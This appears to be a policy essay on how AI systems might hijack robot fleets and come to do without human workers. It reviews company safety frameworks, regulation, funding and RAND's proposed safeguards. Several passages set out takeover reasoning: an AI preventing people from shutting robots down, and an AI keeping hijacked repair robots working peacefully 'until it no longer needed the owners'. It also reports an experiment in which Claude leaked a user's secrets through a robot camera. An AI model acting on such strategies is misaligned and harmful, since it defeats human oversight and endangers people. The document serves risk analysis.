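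The world's robots run on different hardware and software, so a flaw in one company's vacuums gives no access to another company's trucks. This variety would limit a human hacker more than an AI that could run thousands of copies of itself and look for flaws in every product at once. AI is already fairly good at finding flaws. In one of Anthropic's tests, its Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs without hints. Defenders can use the same models, and they can often examine their own code more easily than an attacker can.

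Variety will also protect us less if robots from different manufacturers come to use the same AI model. Feng and colleagues describe update systems that connect whole fleets of robots to shared models. With such systems, robots with different bodies may run the same decision-making software. If the shared model is itself the hostile AI, it doesn't have to break in, because the owners installed it on purpose. Passwords and encryption don't protect against that. Vermeer and colleagues call a compromised robot an "insider threat", a term that fits this case particularly well.

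Central control of updates can help both defenders and attackers. In July 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., the maker of Shark vacuums fixed a flaw through its online service, so owners didn't have to do anything. The researcher who reported the flaw had seen about 674,000 machines that seemed to use the affected feature, although he took control of only one, which he owned. The ability to repair that many robots in a day is a powerful defence against hijacking, but someone who took over the company's update system could change just as many in the same time.

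An AI that took control of robots would also have to prevent people from shutting them down. The owner of a hijacked vacuum can pick it up and take out the battery. Humanoids are heavier and drones in flight are out of reach, but most need to recharge within hours, and people can cut the power to the chargers. Barez wants robots to have a physical emergency brake that works even if the AI has failed. With such a brake, someone close enough to use it could stop a robot even after its software had been hijacked.

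A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose there are N robots of some useful kind and the AI takes over a share s of them. Each stays usable for an average time L before it breaks, runs out of power or meets somebody with a hammer. If the chance of losing a robot is the same every day, the number still working after time t is

H(t) = N × s × e^(−t/L).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a million robots, the AI takes 30% of them, and each lasts 30 days on average. The AI starts with 300,000 robots, and has about 740 after six months and one or two after a year. If it started with ten times as many, it would fall to the same numbers only 69 days later (2.3 times the average lifetime). But if each robot lasted a year on average, the AI would still have about 2,000 of its original 300,000 after five years.

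Real losses would probably be heaviest at the start, while people could still fight back, and then slow. That might leave an AI with more robots in the long run than the formula suggests. But for an AI that needs robots for years, maintaining them would still matter far more than capturing more of them at the start.

Hijacked robots would also have to do unfamiliar jobs. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports that people still have the advantage over robots in unpredictable places. A warehouse robot that an AI sent into the street would therefore probably do badly, however good its new software was.

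### A local disaster, a national one or a step towards extinction

A mass hijacking of robots today would probably cause one or more local disasters. Most home robots are too weak to do much damage, and most factory arms can't leave their factories. Cars and large drones could kill people, but they need fuel or charging. Humanoid robots are still scarce. Most military drones need soldiers to launch them, so controlling their software wouldn't be enough.

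A national disaster seems more plausible in the 2030s if capable robots become common and run on the same few AI models. The damage would be greatest if the robots failed at the same time as water, power and communications, as they do in the Robot Insurgency scenario. Emergency services would have to deal with dangerous machines and broken infrastructure at once, perhaps without working phones, and a great many people could die. But other countries might be able to help, and the number of robots would still fall over time, so it's hard to see how such a disaster could lead to extinction by itself.

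Hijacked robots could contribute to extinction alongside another threat, such as a pathogen. They might make the first stage worse by stopping people from isolating themselves or by delaying the response. They would be less useful for the long search for survivors, because hijacking would not give an AI a way to maintain them unless people had already built robots that repair other robots.

If people do build such robots, hijacking will matter most for upkeep. Many of the obstacles to using stolen robots for an attack hardly apply to upkeep. A robot that already repairs power lines wouldn't need to learn a new job or leave its surroundings, and it would have a charger nearby. It wouldn't matter much that different sites used different machines. The AI would only have to stop people from switching the robots off. It would need a large starting stock of robots to rebuild an economy, and it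 could get them this way without making any itself.

Vermeer and colleagues expect that a large attack by hijacked robots would destroy public trust in the machines and lead to a huge effort to find out what had gone wrong. People would unplug robots everywhere, including the ones the AI needed to keep its own electricity on. An AI that understood this would have a reason not to use the robots as weapons at first. It would do better to let them keep repairing power lines and delivering spare parts, as their owners intended, until it no longer needed the owners.

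## What would change in safety research and policy if robots were counted?

If an AI could come to rely on ordinary repair robots without anyone objecting, someone should measure how close that is, and the companies that build the most capable models are the obvious candidates. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that names dangerous abilities a model might have, sets a threshold for each, and describes the precautions the company will take when a model reaches it. The companies can still pay attention to an ability without a threshold, but their frameworks don't require them to test for it.

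### Where the thresholds are

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to including robots. One of its four thresholds covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security, and Anthropic gives robotics as an example of such a field. Two others cover chemical and biological weapons. The fourth covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely.

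So robotics appears only as something AI might research, not as machines AI might control. For now, Anthropic doesn't test even robotics research. It evaluates only research on AI itself, because it considers this easier to assess and thinks faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November securities filing in which the company said it had met this threshold, the only one it has that mentions robotics, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic did not have to test whether its models can design better robots to reach that conclusion.

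| Framework | Dangers it singles out | Where robots come in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | As one field of research |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI | No threshold |
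| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | As one ability to consider when looking for other risks |

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts an ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Control of robots would probably not count as severe today, because there are so few capable robots to control. But it could in a few years, without any change in the model, if people buy more robots, so someone would have to keep checking.

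In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In the autumn, people found that Astra was also remarkably good at steering robots. OpenAI's framework has a threshold for hacking ability but none for steering robots.

The omission is most noticeable at Google DeepMind, which makes some of the best robot models. In April 2026 the company added a new kind of capability level to its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025), but only in some of its domains. Perlo and colleagues cite the company's robot safety tests as some of the few that exist, but those tests cover whether a robot avoids hurting the people around it, not whether an AI could manage without human workers such as electricians.

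Gaps in company frameworks can spread into law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that such frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. A legislator who starts from the companies' lists of dangers will tend to overlook any danger that isn't on them.

A reasonable defence of these lists is that thresholds for misaligned AI don't depend on how the AI acts. An AI that sabotages a laboratory is covered whether it uses a robot or an email. But Anthropic accepts that the argument for a system's safety may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", meaning that the AI couldn't do serious lasting harm even if it tried. One such limitation, rarely written down, is that AI needs human workers. If robots remove that need, a safety argument that was sound when the company made it could stop being sound without anyone noticing.

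### Abilities that come from the body

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that most AI governance rests on the assumption that a model's abilities come mainly from the computing power and data used to train it. If so, a company can learn roughly what the model can do by testing it before release. They call improvements that come from other sources "non-model gains".

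Some of these gains are already common. A model can do better with more time to think or with good software tools. It can also gain from restricted assets, such as classified data or military hardware. "Embodiment gain" is what a model gains from being connected to sensors and moving parts. Goemans and colleagues discuss it only briefly, as a limit that may emerge in the coming years.

The autumn's robot tests suggest that those years have started. A company could test a language model thoroughly in conversation and learn nothing about whether it can fit a part onto a moving cart. Artificial Analysis tested that ability by giving several models the same simulated body. The same model might get a different result next year if someone connects it to better hands.

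Goemans and colleagues want developers to work with hardware makers to understand how people will use a model in a robot, and they want the firms that build products around a model to share responsibility for its safety. They also consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what any added equipment can achieve. This objection has considerable merit. Astra did much better in that test than other models with the same robot, so the choice of model clearly mattered. That is a reason to keep testing models, and to test them in robots too, since conversation alone wouldn't have revealed the difference.

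### What the law covers

Governments already regulate robots, but mostly familiar kinds. Perlo and colleagues compared policies in the United States, the EU and the UK with the harms that AI-controlled machines might cause. They found that rules were most developed for physical safety and privacy, especially for self-driving cars and drones. For example, the EU requires every drone to have a remote pilot who is responsible for the flight, and the UK requires drones to be able to land safely if they lose contact.

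Rules like these are hard to extend to general-purpose robots. A car stays on the road, but a humanoid robot might work in a warehouse in the morning and a hospital in the afternoon. The EU's Machinery Regulation forbids a machine to act "beyond its defined task and movement space", which is difficult to apply to a robot sold for its ability to do tasks that weren't defined in advance.

Perlo and colleagues identify several gaps. No process exists for certifying robots that move freely between settings, and it isn't clear which regulator would run one. There are few reliable tests of what such robots can do or how safely they do it. Rules for monitoring robots after sale are vague and sometimes inconsistent. One EU law requires manufacturers to keep certain safety records for a year, and another for at least six months. There are almost no policies on job losses or concentrated power.

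The policy question that matters most for extinction is whether AI-controlled robots should be allowed to build other robots. The review raises it in one sentence and finds that policymakers have paid little attention to such questions. To do without people, an AI would need robots that build and repair other robots, so this is arguably a bigger decision than any about emergency stops or liability. Going by the review, none of the three governments has made that decision.

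The review has limits as a guide to extinction risk. It mainly covers civilian machines and leaves out China, which it acknowledges may soon have some of the most comprehensive rules. Many of the harms it covers, such as people falling in love with robots, have nothing to do with extinction. A government could fill nearly every gap the review lists and still not know whether its power grid could run without human workers.

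Rules for robots are also harder to comply with than to write. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson note that the EU's AI Act treats most advanced uses of physical AI as high-risk, and so imposes duties on oversight, reliability and security, but that nobody has good technical ways of meeting those duties for robots.

### Billions for robots, little for their safety

By mid-2026, companies had raised more than $18.7 billion to build robot foundation models and humanoids, according to the Physical AI Safety Institute. About $7.9 billion went to companies that focus on the models and $10.8 billion to those that focus on humanoids. The institute believes that dedicated funding for the safety of these models "rounds to zero", and it knows of no other part of advanced AI where safety funding is so small relative to investment.

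The institute is a new charity that asks its readers for donations, so it benefits if the gap looks wide. The comparison is also rough, because some of the $18.7 billion will pay for factories and salaries that have little to do with making AI more capable, and the institute could easily have overlooked safety work that companies fund from their ordinary budgets. But even if it missed tens of millions of dollars, safety would still have received less than $187 million, which is 1% of $18.7 billion.

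This matters more if safeguards for chatbots fail on robots, and the Physical AI Safety Institute gives some reasons to think they might. In one experiment, a user asked Claude for confidential material while it was steering a robot. The model normally refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text, but it photographed the material with the robot's camera and handed over the pictures. Its safeguard seems to have applied to leaking secrets in text rather than to leaking them in general.

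Robots also tend to carry their models onboard, because a robot that loses its connection halfway through a task is no use. This gives a thief or hacker a better chance of stripping out the safeguards than with a chatbot, whose company can keep the model on its own servers and watch for misuse. Teaching a model to behave also takes a very large number of examples of what not to do, which are cheap to write but expensive to act out with a real machine.

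The institute's other reason is now weaker. It argued that robot models are built differently from language models, so methods for controlling one may not work on the other, and that language models perform poorly when they control robots directly. Within months, language models were controlling robots directly and well. If this becomes the normal way to run a robot, the robot will at least have the safeguards built into the language model. But the camera experiment would then be more worrying, because it used the same arrangement.

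Alt and colleagues add that mistakes with robots are harder to undo. A company that discovers a fault in a chatbot can withdraw the chatbot in minutes. Withdrawing a fleet of robots might mean sending people to warehouses, hospitals and homes. The company could keep every robot permanently connected so that it can shut them down remotely, but an attacker could also use that connection to break in.

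More money for this field would not necessarily produce the research that matters most for extinction. The Physical AI Safety Institute plans to train researchers to study the inner workings of robot models, attack them, detect when they face situations they can't handle, and secure whole fleets. These projects are sensible, and securing fleets would make robots harder to hijack, but none would measure how much of the work of maintaining power stations and chip factories can be done by machines. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals and Cotra's suggested count of essential human jobs address that question more directly.

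### RAND's safeguards and what they would cost

RAND's paper on hijacked robots has the most detailed list of precautions, which Vermeer and colleagues arrange as a pyramid. The base is safe design, such as software that guides a faulty robot to a place where it can wait to be collected. The middle level is security requirements to prevent tampering and hacking. The top level is laws, including manufacturer liability and outright bans.

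Their main design principle is that a robot should have only the abilities its job requires. For example, a robot that doesn't need hands or a powerful computer shouldn't have them. This would make a hijacked robot less useful to a hostile AI. The principle conflicts with the aim of humanoid robot companies, which are trying to sell one machine that can do everything.

Some of the possible rules are quite strict:

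- Only narrow AI, built for a particular task, could control a mobile robot. General AI could not write or install its control software without a person's approval.
- Robots would accept wireless signals only from authorised controllers, and would receive software updates only while plugged in at an approved charging station.
- Civilian robots could not carry weapons.
- Nobody could automate the whole process of making, assembling and delivering hazardous materials.

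The last of these would probably help most against an extinction attempt that starts with a pathogen or a toxic substance, because at least one step would still require a person. The rule on updates would make it harder to take over a million robots in an afternoon, but it would also slow down repairs.

The abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, and Vermeer and colleagues find "few—if any" restrictions that would reduce the risk everywhere without a meaningful economic loss. They think broad bans are undesirable or unworkable in all but the most sensitive settings. Inspectors would struggle to check so many machines, and some manufacturers would follow the letter of a ban while ignoring its purpose. Keeping general AI out of robots would probably mean a greater loss after the autumn's results, because general AI now controls some robots better than specialised software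 does.

They also want the United States to stop China from dominating the robot industry. It's hard to see how a country could compete to build the best robots while forbidding its companies to make the most capable ones. Without some agreement between the two governments, the United States seems likely to put competition ahead of such a ban.

The listed rules concentrate on robots that might hurt somebody and include little on robots that maintain infrastructure. A machine that replaces transformers would pass nearly all of them. A government worried about extinction might want a different sort of rule, such as one requiring people to keep doing some essential part of running the power grid. That would cost money every year and would look absurd to anyone who thought the danger remote. It would also stop working if an AI could force people to do the job.

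### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Armed robots are the subject of separate international negotiations. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text.

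The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. So even if there is a text by the end of 2028, it may not bind the countries with the largest drone fleets.

The requirements in a weapons agreement could matter as much as its legal status. Making a commander legally responsible for each attack may restrain the commander, but it wouldn't restrain an AI that has taken over the weapons. A requirement that weapons be physically unable to fire until a person acts would be a real obstacle to such an AI. Armies will like that requirement less, because one of their main reasons for wanting drones that can finish an attack alone is that jamming can cut the radio link to the operator. A weapons agreement also won't cover the robots that carry spare parts.

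### The case for worrying about other things first

People can make a strong case for leaving robots out of safety frameworks. Safety teams are small, and testing whether a robot can load a dishwasher takes time away from work on pathogens. The dangers that already have thresholds also seem nearer. For example, OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the company's highest level of concern for hacking when no model could reliably put a plate in a rack.

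Work on pathogens also protects against some of what robots might do later. If robots would add to the risk mainly by hunting down survivors of a pandemic, preventing the pandemic prevents that too. Halving the chance of the pandemic halves the risk from this pathway, whatever machines exist by then. This is probably the best argument for the current priorities. It's less convincing for pathways in which AI systems build a robot economy before turning on people, because the robots would already exist before any pathogen was released.

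Another argument is that companies should test the model that makes the plans, whatever machine carries them out, because it matters little whether a model controls a robot if it has no tendency to harm people. Perlo and colleagues discuss a version of this argument and agree that safer language models would help, but they think some dangers arise only when a model is part of a machine in a particular place. The camera experiment supports their view, since a text-only test would have wrongly predicted what the model did with a robot.

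Tests of a model's intentions also may not work. Developers test for dangerous abilities partly in case they have misjudged those intentions, so they need to know what the model could do with the machines available, including machines it doesn't yet control.

These arguments are good reasons not to move half of a pathogen team onto robots, but much weaker reasons not to track what robots can do. At the price of Toropov's robot tests, a hundred attempts would cost around $500 in model fees, plus the cost of the robot and someone to look after it. A company could test every major model on a set of repair tasks and publish the results. Cotra's count of the jobs that still need a person would take more effort, but a small team could repeat it every year, which would give companies and governments some warning before no such jobs were left.
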